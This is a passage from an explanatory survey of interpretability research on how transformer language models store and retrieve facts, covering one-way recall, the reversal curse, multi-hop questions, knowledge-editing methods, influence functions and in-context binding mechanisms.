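Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) describe a different division of labour in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*. They tested a 12-layer version of GPT-2 on 225 prompts about capitals and found that two attention heads carried the country's name to the final position, where a late MLP layer turned "France" into "Paris". They report similar steps in larger models, up to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The two accounts disagree about whether the main lookup happens at the subject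 or at the end of the prompt, but in both the lookup takes the country as input and outputs the capital.

### Why recall of this kind runs one way

In a forward query, the subject enters the first layer as tokens, and keys in the early layers respond to it. The attribute first appears on the value side of some component and builds up towards the last layer, where the model converts it into a next-token probability. A reverse query would need a key that responds to the attribute and a value that leads to the subject's name.

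The formula shows why the first arrangement doesn't supply the second. An entry with key k and value v adds σ(k·h + c) v. If h contains the pattern for Michael Jordan, k·h is large and the layer adds v, "plays basketball". If h contains only "plays basketball", k·h is large only if k and v happen to be similar, and training on the forward fact gives no reason to expect that. Even then, the entry would add v again, not k, because k is a row of W₁ and the layer uses those rows only to detect patterns.

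Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of language models, made this argument on social media in September 2023, soon after Berglund and colleagues published their results. He described "A is B" as an entry in an asymmetric look-up table, in which B→A would be a separate entry. In his example, the sentence about Tom Cruise's mother, a neuron at the token "Cruise" detects "Tom" as the previous token, triggers the output "Mary" and prepares the model to output "Lee" and "Pfeiffer" next. Producing "Tom Cruise" from his mother's name would involve different parameters. Training on the forward sentence strengthens the first set of parameters but not the second.

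Nanda could not think of a fix and saw little reason to expect one, since information in a transformer flows only from inputs to outputs. By contrast, he said, when a fact is in the context, the model needs no stored entry for it. The model can follow a general procedure that works for any name, such as attending to the subject of the first sentence and copying it.

This argument relies on how transformers work in general, and Nanda did not measure a network that had just learned the Tom Cruise sentence. It explains why learning the forward fact need not create the reverse one, but doesn't rule out a model learning to store both. Geva and colleagues' experiments don't settle that either, because all their queries named the subject and asked for the attribute. They support the premise that recognising the subject and producing the attribute happen in different places, but the rest of the argument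 is inferred.

### Beyond "facts sit in MLP layers"

Geva and colleagues' own results complicated the simplest version of the account, which places each fact in an MLP layer. They used the attention heads' weights to determine which output tokens each head would promote if it attended to a given subject token. For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, some head ranked the correct attribute among its top ten output tokens for a token of the subject's name. In GPT-2, these subject-to-attribute mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in the upper half of the network, and some heads held hundreds of them.

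This changes where the facts are stored, but each stored mapping still works in only one direction. Like an MLP entry, an attention head reads a vector at one position through one set of weights and writes a result through another. A head that turns "France" into "Paris" cannot turn "Paris" into "France" unless training also put that mapping into its weights.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that models recall a fact through several partial mechanisms whose contributions add up. They worked mainly with Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and measured how much each component raised or lowered the score of each possible answer. They also split every attention head's contribution into a part from the subject's tokens and a part from the relation's tokens.

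Some heads read almost only the subject. One of these pushes "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of", where it is the wrong kind of answer. Others read almost only the relation. Given "has the capital city", they push many cities at once, by nearly the same amounts whichever country the prompt names. Mixed heads do both jobs, and the MLP layers also raise many answers of the right type. No part is reliable alone, but the correct answer is usually the only one that both the subject and the relation support, so it ends up with the highest total. (The relation heads' indifference to the subject seemed weaker in larger models, though Chughtai and colleagues call that result preliminary.)

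The relation heads may explain why Lampinen and colleagues' fine-tuned model preferred the same few names whatever description it got. A component that responds to the form of a question and promotes every name it has learned to produce in that setting would behave this way. This is only a resemblance, because Chughtai and colleagues studied neither reversal nor fine-tuning. But the relation heads show how a model can strongly promote an answer without any link from the specific subject or description in the prompt.

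A result that seems to favour two-way storage comes from Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. They asked whether everything a model does between an enriched subject and its answer could reduce to one simple formula per relation:

o ≈ Wᵣ s + bᵣ

Here s is the vector at the subject's last token in a middle layer, and o is the final vector from which the model predicts the attribute. Wᵣ and bᵣ are a matrix and a vector for the relation r, such as "plays the instrument". The researchers estimated Wᵣ and bᵣ from eight examples per relation, by computing how small changes in s alter o, then tested the formula on other subjects. For 48% of the 47 relations, the formula gave the same next token as the full model for most subjects. It failed for other relations, such as a company's chief executive, even though the full model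 answered those questions correctly. It also did badly on the subject's embedding instead of the enriched vector.

They also used an approximate inverse of Wᵣ to calculate how to change the vector for Miles Davis so that the model would answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet". They report that edits of this kind can control the model's output.

The researchers inverted Wᵣ themselves, so the result doesn't show that the stored relation works in both directions. Wᵣ is their summary of what several layers do together, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the model has a component that applies the inverse. The edit also starts from a known subject and takes its target from another subject, in this case the guitarist Cat Stevens. An instrument alone couldn't identify a musician, because many people play the trumpet. At most, the result means that the subject's vector and the attribute are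 related simply enough for someone outside the model to calculate one from the other.

Most of these experiments used models that were small or old even by the standards of 2023. Later work has kept the broad outline but revised much of the detail. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that several mechanisms contribute additively to recall, and finds that the signal is more concentrated in individual heads for relations with a narrower range of possible answers. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that the roles of MLP and attention layers vary between model families. In models based on Alibaba's Qwen, early attention layers contribute more than MLP layers to recall at the subject's last token, the reverse of what Geva and colleagues found in GPT-2. That paper relies on causal tracing, which damages a prompt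 and then restores parts of the computation.

The most detailed revision comes from Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. For 2,000 facts that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly and 2,000 that Qwen3 8B did, they looked for the smallest set of layers that had to process the subject. They froze the subject's vector at successive layers to find the point after which it needed no more processing. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they let a few of the layers up to that point process "Angela Merkel" and gave the others data from "Bill Gates". If the model still answered "German", the layers given the Gates data were unnecessary.

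That point came early, on average at layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen. This supports the one-way argument's claim that models recognise the subject in the early layers. But no single layer was enough. Counting the embedding, the average route took about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, often skipping layers. When the researchers allowed a route to end later, they found a different set of layers that also worked for 80.1% of facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These backup routes were longer and ended much deeper, at about layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. Hochman and colleagues call the view that specific MLP layers hold the facts "simplistic and misleading".

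The search probably missed many routes, because it covered only two kinds. It also doesn't show whether models use the backups when nobody interferes with the computation, or whether the backups are just leftovers from training.

The one-way argument doesn't require a fact to have a single location, since the several routes from Merkel to "German" all run in the same direction. But redundancy makes it harder to prove by inspection that no reverse route exists, because an investigator who finds none in one layer may have missed one in another. It also makes edits harder to interpret. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit can succeed by disrupting a necessary step, without changing the place where the fact is stored.

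### Two stored facts in one pass

A question such as "Who is the mother of the author of this novel?" requires two stored facts, and the model has to recall the author before it can look up the author's mother. The literature calls this middle answer the bridge entity. Chaudhry and colleagues' reasoning model could handle similar chains by writing the middle step down. A model that doesn't write it down has to do both lookups in one pass through its layers.

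Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied prompts like "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They built 82,020 such queries and tested six models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters on samples of them. They excluded queries that a model could still answer with part of the question missing (for example, "The spouse of Imagine is"), because the model might be answering those from a direct association.

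To read the vectors, they used a technique called Patchscopes. It copies a vector from inside the model into a second prompt that asks for a description of some entity, and the text that the model then writes reveals which entity the vector represents. In the 32-layer Llama 3 8B, the bridge first became readable at the word "Imagine", on average at layer 8.9. The answer first became readable at the end of the prompt, on average at layer 13.5. Where the model knew both facts separately but got the combined question wrong, the bridge appeared later, at layer 11.9. (In all six models the method detected the bridge in only 41–78% of cases, so these averages leave out many queries.)

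Biran and colleagues attribute these failures to the order of the layers. If the weights that link John Lennon to Yoko Ono are in the early layers, and "John Lennon" first appears after those layers, the second lookup has nothing to match. To test this, they copied a vector from a later layer into the same position in an earlier layer and let the computation continue, so that the bridge entity could pass through the early layers. For 32–66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the position, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer.

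The success rate is generous because it counts a question as solved if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 possible pairs. Someone who didn't know the answer couldn't tell which pair to use. Even so, the patched vector came from the model's own processing of the same prompt, so it brought in no outside information. Both facts were stored in the weights, but the model couldn't reach one of them because its key appeared too late.

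Newer evidence supports this order for two-step questions. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) finds strong evidence of the bridge by layer 5 of the model it analyses, after which the probability of the final answer starts to rise. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen and colleagues replaced a model's MLP layers with a component that is easier to interpret, and mapped which internal features influence which others. A companion study applied this method to a frontier model answering "the capital of the state containing Dallas". The researchers could see and manipulate an internal step representing "Texas" between Dallas and Austin.

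The order breaks down for longer chains. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Patchscopes on questions with two, three and four steps. With two steps, the bridge entity became readable before the answer, as Biran and colleagues had found. With four steps in Llama 3 8B, the final answer became readable at the end of the prompt at layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity became readable at the subject only at layer 5.6. This could not happen if the model worked through the steps in order.

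Liu and colleagues propose that the early layers retrieve many possibly relevant facts at once, guided by the whole question, and that later attention layers select among them. The answer that appears early would then be a guess, possibly based on an association between the words of the question and the answer. The evidence is mixed on how much this guess matters. In the older GPT-J, confidence in the right answer fell more when they disturbed early activations near the end of the prompt than when they disturbed the subject. The effect was much smaller in Llama 3. Patchscopes is also noisy in the early layers, and Liu and colleagues had to filter its output to check their results. It seems safe to say that the lookup-by-lookup account holds for two steps but can't be the whole explanation for four.

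Knowing each fact is not enough to answer a question that combines them. Even when Llama 3 8B answered every component question correctly, it got 41% of two-step questions and 59% of four-step questions wrong.

How well a model can use a stored fact can also depend on whether it learned the fact in pretraining or fine-tuning. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports on Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o after fine-tuning on invented facts. Without writing out steps, the models could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they knew from pretraining. The backup routes that Hochman and colleagues found may explain this. A fact that a model met many times in pretraining might be available in later layers as well as early ones, while a fact from fine-tuning might have only one route. Neither study tested this, but one could check whether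 a fact from fine-tuning has a backup route.

Recent models are much better at combining stored facts than the ones in these studies. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, models had to answer questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died (86, so radon) without writing out any steps. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions right, against 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4. So better models can combine more facts before they run out of layers, and the part of the context–weights gap that comes from combining facts should shrink as models improve.

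Models can fail to combine two facts even when both are in the prompt. In a newer instalment of the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu (2026) gave models three people's birth years and three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, then asked for the birth year of one of those others. The model has to follow one link and then read off a year. Even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, no model reliably beat guessing, which gets a third of the questions right, though the largest transformers showed a first sign of doing so. So when a model fails to combine two stored facts in one pass, it may be unable to do two dependent steps at all, whether the facts come from its weights or the prompt.

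Extra layers, or a second run through the early ones, can help with two-step questions because the entries the model needs are already in its weights. The one-way account predicts that neither would help with a reverse query, because the weights would have no entry under "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Biran and colleagues' method could test that prediction on a model fine-tuned with the Daphne Barrington sentences. If moving a vector back to an earlier layer made the model produce her name, that would be strong evidence against restricted storage.

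## Editing stored facts and tracing them to training data

If a stored fact is a one-way link from a subject to an attribute, a researcher who finds the link should be able to rewrite it. The model should then give the new answer to forward queries but keep its old answers to reverse queries. Another test traces an answer back to the training sentences that made the model more likely to give it. Under the one-way account, a sentence should make the answer more likely if it states the fact in the same order as the query, but have little effect if it uses the opposite order.

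### Locating and rewriting one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method for each half of this job. To locate a fact, they used causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal, and the researchers save every internal vector. In the second, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, so the model loses track of the subject and "Seattle" becomes less likely. The third run has the same noise, but the researchers restore one vector, at one token and one layer, to its value from the normal run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that vector carries information the model needs:

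indirect effect = P(Seattle | noise, one vector restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

Averaged across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at the subject's last token, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only what an MLP layer adds at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Vectors at the end of the prompt also mattered, as expected, since the answer comes next. These results fit the recall sequence that Geva and colleagues described.

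To rewrite a fact, Meng and colleagues used rank-one editing (ROME), which changes only W₂, the second matrix of one MLP layer. They treated W₂ as a memory that turns a key k into a value v = W₂k. The key here is the layer's whole pattern of activations, σ(W₁h + b₁), at the subject's last token, so it differs from the single rows of W₁ that Geva, Schuster and colleagues examined. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the method works as follows:

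1. It computes a key k\* for the Space Needle by averaging the activation pattern over 50 short random texts that end with the name.
2. It searches for a value v\* that would make the model answer "Paris" if the layer produced it at that position. A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a".
3. It adds a correction to W₂ so that k\* now produces v\*.

The correction is

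Ŵ₂ = W₂ + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − W₂k\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C records how activation patterns vary across a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying Ŵ₂ by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other pattern k, the output changes by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, which is small unless k resembles k\*. The correction is rank-one because it is a single column multiplied by a single row. In effect, it adds one detector and its output to the lookup.

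Meng and colleagues tested this on CounterFact, a set of deliberately false facts. After each of 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, they compared the probabilities of the false and true answers. The false answer was more likely in 100% of cases for the edited prompt and in 96.4% for paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was more likely in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. When they fine-tuned a single layer instead, that figure was 40.4%. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, and it still gave astronomy as the physicist Robert Millikan's field.

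A successful edit shows that one new entry keyed on the subject is enough to change the attribute the model gives for that subject. The later layers read the inserted value and use it in sentences the researchers never optimised for. The edit doesn't show that training had stored the old fact the same way.

### What changes along with an edited fact

Meng and colleagues noted that their edits work in only one direction, so changing both "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and its reverse takes two edits. In *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) measured how often an edit carries over to reverse queries. One of their edits makes Paris the capital of England. They tested the forward direction by asking which country Paris is the capital of, and the reverse by asking for the capital of England. They kept only cases in which the unedited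 model knew the original reverse fact, in this example that England's capital is London. They also asked yes/no questions, such as whether the capital of England is Paris.

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B. AlphaEdit and MEMIT are later methods related to rank-one editing. In-context editing puts the new fact in the prompt along with worked examples, without changing the weights.

| Method | Forward | Reverse, open question | Reverse, yes/no |
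|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 96.41% | 0.26% | 9.37% |
| Rank-one editing | 98.69% | 0.24% | 34.86% |
| MEMIT | 97.72% | 0.19% | 28.88% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.45% | 0.88% | 30.24% |
| In-context editing | 97.99% | 51.78% | 76.83% |

The yes/no scores probably overstate how well the edited model can recall facts in reverse. The question names Paris, so the model can check the fact in the forward direction, as it can with multiple-choice options.

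The open question is also harder than the one Berglund and colleagues asked about invented celebrities, because the edited model still has a stored answer, London, that could outweigh a weak reverse link to Paris. But Xu and colleagues found that for most weight-editing methods, the log-probability of the new answer was no higher than in the unedited model. Competition from the old answer can't explain that, since even a weak link should have raised the log-probability. The old answer does seem to matter for in-context editing, where most failures were returns to the original fact.

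The reverse result for rank-one editing follows almost directly from the formula. The method picks a key that represents the subject and optimises a value that produces the object, but it never creates a key for England. The fine-tuning result is more informative because fine-tuning does not assume that facts have keys and values. Fine-tuning also left reverse accuracy near zero, which reproduces the reversal curse with facts that contradict what the model already knows.

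Whether an edit carries over also seems to depend on how the model organised its knowledge before the edit. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on a dataset of relational knowledge can produce bilinear internal representations. A bilinear form scores a pair of entities as sᵀMᵣo, where Mᵣ is a matrix for the relation, and the same matrix can be used starting from either entity. In models with this structure, editing one fact correctly updated its reverse and the facts that depended on it. Models without it suffered from the reversal curse, and their edits did not spread. Editing methods therefore do not inevitably produce one-way edits.

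Guo and colleagues report that even in masked diffusion models, which can predict in both directions, a weight change fitted to one key can fail on the reverse query. They fix this by constructing keys from both sides of the statement and installing both, so a two-way edit takes two entries in these models too.

Changing a fact should change more than the answer to the reverse query. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested the wider effects of several thousand edits. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the model should also name Prince as that person's sibling, and it should include the new sibling's profession when asked about the professions of Prince's siblings. The edit should also hold under his full name, Prince Roger Nelson, but should not change the model's answer about his mother. The researchers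 counted only edits that had worked and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand.

Averaged over all the tests, the weight-editing methods scored only 38–66%, depending on the model. Edits carried over well to other names for the subject, with at least 86.8% accuracy in every setting, but much less well to implied facts. In GPT-2, the three weight-editing methods averaged 26.5–39.1% on logical consequences, such as the symmetry of the sibling relation, and 13.6–39.1% on questions that combined the edited fact with another.

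The success with other names fits a lookup keyed on the subject, since the early layers may turn two names for the same person into similar keys. The failures on combined questions are harder to interpret, since models often fail to combine even unedited facts. Choosing questions that the model answered correctly before the edit only partly solves this problem, because the model may have answered some of them from a direct association between question and answer, which the edit would not change.

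Edits also damaged facts that should have stayed the same. On questions about other properties of the edited subject, such as Prince's mother, GPT-2 scored only 34.4–39.1%. The formula for rank-one editing suggests a reason. Step 3 replaces the layer's entire output for the subject, which may have contributed to other facts about Prince, but the penalty in step 2 protects only the continuation of "Prince is a". So editing one fact can change others, which would not happen in a table with a separate entry for each fact.

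Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than changing the weights. Cohen and colleagues began the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact, and on average this beat rank-one editing by 29 points on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. For edits to popular subjects, the prompt scored 57.2% on logical consequences, while rank-one editing scored 22.0%. This is the context–weights gap again, but it differs from the gap in fine-tuning experiments because an edit can damage the facts the model needs for the inference, while the prompt leaves all other stored facts intact. The error types also suggest damage. In a sample of 200 failures after rank-one edits to LLaMA, the model gave the old answer in only 20.5%, abstained in 45% and gave another wrong answer in 34.5%.

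### Does a successful edit show where the fact was?

Meng and colleagues found that edits worked best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, where causal tracing had also found the largest effects. They took this agreement as evidence that the MLP layers there store the facts. But both results were averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether tracing could predict which layer to edit for each individual fact.

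They used GPT-J and 652 facts from CounterFact that it completed correctly. For each fact, they traced the effect of the MLP layers and then applied rank-one edits at nine layers separately. They measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. If the location of the old fact mattered, edits should have worked better in layers where that fact had a large tracing effect.

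A stronger tracing effect did not predict a more successful edit. In layer 6, the editing method's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was near zero. In statistical models fitted by Hase and colleagues, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and both together explained 94.8%. For many facts, tracing pointed to layers outside 4–9, the range that researchers usually edit, yet edits inside this range worked.

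The weak relationship may be partly due to the edits' high success rate. Average success was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, which left little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. But the relationship was just as weak when the researchers scored edits on paraphrases or similar subjects, and when they used another model or other editing methods. They also tried other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all these tests, tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation. The link was strongest when the edit forced the correct answer from a noisy subject, the condition most like causal tracing.

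Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, though only some happen to do so. A strong edit to one layer may override information that the model has gathered over several others. On this view, tracing may correctly show which vectors carry the fact while the model computes, without helping to find where an edit would change the answer. The experiments covered short factual prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so the results might differ for other kinds of knowledge or larger models.

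*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives a more specific explanation of how editing a layer can change the model's answer even if that layer played no part in recalling the old fact. An MLP layer's activation pattern has more dimensions than its output (3,072 against 768 in one model they studied), so W₂ must ignore most of them. The patterns for the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum may differ along a direction that W₂ ignores. Activation along another direction might be able to change the model's answer but normally be the same for both subjects. A rank-one edit can connect the two directions, so that the difference along the first produces a new output.

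To check whether such connections exist, they searched MLP layers for directions that would change the answer from "Paris" to "Rome". They found some that worked, but the effect disappeared when they removed the part that W₂ ignores. Replacing the layer's entire activation pattern with the pattern for the other landmark also had a negligible effect, so the layer had not been supplying the answer. In GPT-2 XL, rank-one edits across a wide range of middle layers were roughly equivalent to this kind of intervention. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) reached a similar conclusion by computing the best possible edit for a given location. In its example, the best edits at random locations could be as effective as retraining the whole model.

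*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) replies to this objection but accepts much of it. The paper confirmed that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, and that edits guided by it often work no better than updating the entire model. Guo, Syed and colleagues argued that causal tracing mainly finds the components that turn a recalled fact into an answer. In three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they instead looked for the MLP layers that add the fact to the subject's vector. For athletes, these were the layers where a simple classifier's accuracy at reading the correct sport from the vector rose quickly. They then fine-tuned only those layers to change the sports the models associated with some athletes.

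The resulting edits were more robust. On multiple-choice questions, which were not used in training, these models chose the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than models edited elsewhere. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the original sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63% of the supposedly removed facts came back when the researchers had used causal tracing to choose where to edit, but only about 20% came back after edits to the lookup layers.

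This shows that location can matter when edits are judged by whether they last and carry over to new formats, not just by whether the answer changes. The evidence is narrow, though. The retraining comparison was informative only for individual athletes, who could play one of three sports. When the researchers changed a whole sport at once, most locations did about equally well. They also didn't test reverse queries, so the results support a subject-to-attribute lookup but don't show that it is the only record of the fact.

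Hase and colleagues' result also limits what the reverse-edit tests can show about the original fact. Suppose a model had a two-way record that Paris is the capital of France, and an edit overrode it by adding a forward link from Paris to England. The model would still name London as England's capital, just as it would if all its facts were one-way. So the tests show that most edits create one-way links, but not that the overridden facts were one-way.

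### Which training sentences made an answer more likely?

Influence functions avoid this problem because they don't insert anything into the model. They estimate how an output would change if a given sentence had one more copy in the training data. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied them to models of up to 52 billion parameters. For a training sentence z and an answer with log-probability f, the classical formula is

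influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

θ stands for the model's weights. ∇L(z, θ) lists how much the loss on the sentence changes as each weight changes, and ∇f(θ) is the same list for the log-probability of the answer. The formula has a minus sign because training moves the weights in the direction opposite to ∇L. H measures the curvature of the total training loss, so multiplying by H⁻¹ shrinks changes that would quickly make the model worse on its other data. A large positive influence means that training on the sentence would make the answer more likely. H is far too large to compute for such models, so Grosse and colleagues used an approximation.

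The effect of order emerged from a study of what had taught a model to complete "The first President of the United States was" with "George Washington". The most influential training texts all contained a phrase similar to the prompt, followed by the name.

They then tested this with invented facts. For the prompt "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" and the answer "Zorald Pfaff", they wrote sentences that were not in the training data and computed the influence each would have. Rewordings had a strong influence as long as they kept the meaning and put the name after the description. Sentences that put the name first had much less influence.

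The reversed sentence "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" still had some influence, but it had just as much when the researchers removed everything about the presidency. So it only made the name more likely in general, without linking it to the office. A second invented fact, about a substance called gleem, showed the same pattern. The same kind of general increase in probability could explain why Lampinen and colleagues' fine-tuned model was biased toward certain names.

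The effect also appeared in translation. For a query that asked the 52-billion-parameter model to translate English into Mandarin, the most influential texts mostly had the English first. Reversing the order generally cut their influence by at least a factor of ten. In one example the drop was smaller, from 0.116 to 0.030, but a text with only the Mandarin scored 0.020, so little of the remaining influence came from the pairing.

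Grosse and colleagues' explanation is similar to Nanda's argument about lookup tables, but it is about layers. "George Washington" at the start of a sentence trains the lower layers to represent him as input, while "George Washington" as an answer trains the upper layers to produce him. These layers have separate weights, so updating one set doesn't change the other. Averaged over many queries, influence was spread roughly evenly across the layers. This fits the redundant routes found by Hochman and colleagues better than it fits a single store.

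The method has several limits. It estimates the effect of a small change near the final weights, so it would miss a process in which a model gradually reorganises itself and learns to generalise across word order, a possibility Grosse and colleagues leave open. They also considered only the weights of MLP layers, so they would miss a reverse link that formed in the attention heads, which hold some subject-to-attribute mappings. They searched only part of the training data, which leaves gaps in the George Washington result but doesn't affect the Astrobia sentences, which they wrote themselves.

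The estimates may also be inaccurate. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested the method on several tasks in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* and found it performed poorly in most settings. They blame errors in approximating H⁻¹ and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged. Their most basic objection is that a change in the weights doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in behaviour.

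These doubts are less serious because influence functions are not the only evidence on word order. Berglund and colleagues used fine-tuning to test directly what influence functions approximate, the effect of training examples on a model, and they also found no sign of a reverse link. Grosse and colleagues examined pretrained models, so the two results cover different stages of training.

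## Measurements of how models read facts from the context

Models can reverse a fact stated in their prompt, and the common explanation is that attention can reach the sentence from either end. Researchers have tested this by swapping internal vectors between prompts and checking how the answer changes.

### A worked prompt

The prompt "Pete loves jam. Ann loves pie." could be followed by a forward question, "What does Ann love?", or a reverse question, "Who loves pie?" The steps below illustrate what the architecture allows and are not measurements.

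Attention heads at the question's positions can read the vectors at every token of both sentences, so "Pete" and "Ann" are as available as "jam" and "pie".

The vectors at "Ann" and "pie" hold different information, though. The causal mask blocks attention to later words, so the vector at "Ann" can't contain anything about pie. A head in an early layer may have copied information about Ann into the vector at "pie".

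This makes the forward question easy, because a head at the end of the prompt can search for whatever goes with Ann, find a match at "pie", and copy "pie" to that position.

The model can't answer the reverse question the same way, because nothing at "Ann" marks her as the person who loves pie. But the "pie" in the question matches the "pie" in the statement, and the vector there may include information about Ann that the model can use to find her name. The model could also number the statements as it reads and mark both "Ann" and "pie" as belonging to statement two. It could then use either word to find the number, and the number to find the other word.

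A model fine-tuned on the same two sentences has none of these vectors to read, unless it can somehow retrieve the training text as a past episode.

### Binding identifiers

The first detailed account of this process resembles the numbering idea. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model statements such as "Alice lives in the capital city of France", followed by one that put Bob in Thailand's capital, and asked which city one of them lived in. They proposed that the model attaches an abstract label, a binding identifier, to each name and each country. It then answers by finding the country whose label goes with the label of the person in the question. They wrote this as a sum:

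vector at the *k*-th name = f(name) + b(*k*)
vector at the *k*-th country = g(country) + d(*k*)

Here f and g encode the word, while b and d encode the label. The label depends only on *k*, the pair's place in the order, not on the name or country in the pair.

In their swap experiments, they replaced the vectors at the first country in one prompt with the vectors at a country from another prompt, and held all the other vectors fixed. The model then connected Alice to the new country and still answered correctly about Bob. Replacing the vectors at a name had the matching effect. So the vector at "France" doesn't contain "Alice", because if it did, the replacement would have broken the link.

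They also altered the position information that attention uses, so that the two names appeared to have swapped places. The answers barely changed, which means the label is part of the vector and doesn't depend on the token's position.

Finally, they changed only the labels. They estimated the difference between second-pair and first-pair labels by averaging over 500 samples, then used it to swap the two countries' labels. Accuracy on the original pairings fell from 99–100% to 0–3%. Swapping the names' labels instead had the same effect, and swapping both sets brought accuracy back to 97–99%. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect on accuracy.

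These labels let the model answer the reverse question despite the mask. It can mark "Ann" as belonging to pair two before it reads "pie", because the mark doesn't depend on her partner. The scheme favours neither direction, which Feng and Steinhardt checked with statements that bind a name, a country and a hobby. They asked for each item given each of the others, including the name given the hobby that came after it. Accuracy was 100% in all six arrangements. Swapping one set of labels reduced it to 3% or less, and swapping both restored it.

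The labels also carried over between tasks. Labels estimated from prompts about food restored accuracy on the capitals task to 80%, compared with 88% for the task's own labels and 31% for random vectors. Feng and Steinhardt found an exception in a multiple-choice task where a 13-billion-parameter model read the lettered options before the question. They changed the letter the model gave for "Negative" by copying only the vectors at the ends of the option lines from a prompt with the letters swapped. The text at those positions was identical in both prompts, so the vectors must have contained information about the preceding letter. This is the other route in the worked prompt, where the vector at a later item's position already contains information about the earlier item.

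### Positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval

Feng and Steinhardt's main tests used two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, extended the lists to 20 statements and found that order labels alone no longer explained the answers. They studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, and ten tasks. (All nine models did two of the tasks, and two models did all ten.)

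Their design used pairs of prompts. In one example, the first prompt states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The second states that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers copied the vector at the final token of the second prompt into the first, just before the layer where the model retrieves its answer. The new answer shows what information the copied vector held:

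| Information in the copied vector | Mechanism | Answer to the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The second statement | Positional | jam |
| The statement about Ann | Lexical | ale |
| A pointer to the word "pie" | Reflexive | pie |
| Nothing that affects retrieval | None | tea |

The positional mechanism resembles Feng and Steinhardt's identifiers. In Gemma 2 2B with 20 statements, it controlled the answer when the copied vector pointed to the beginning or end of the list. When the vector pointed to the middle, this mechanism explained only about 20% of answers, and many others came from neighbouring statements, as if the model encoded position only roughly. For these middle positions, the model relied more on the lexical and reflexive mechanisms.

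Which of the two mechanisms took over depended on where the requested item appeared in its statement. When the item came last, as in "What does Ann love?", the models mainly used the lexical mechanism. When it came first, as in "Who loves pie?", they used the reflexive one. For the middle item of three, they used a mixture.

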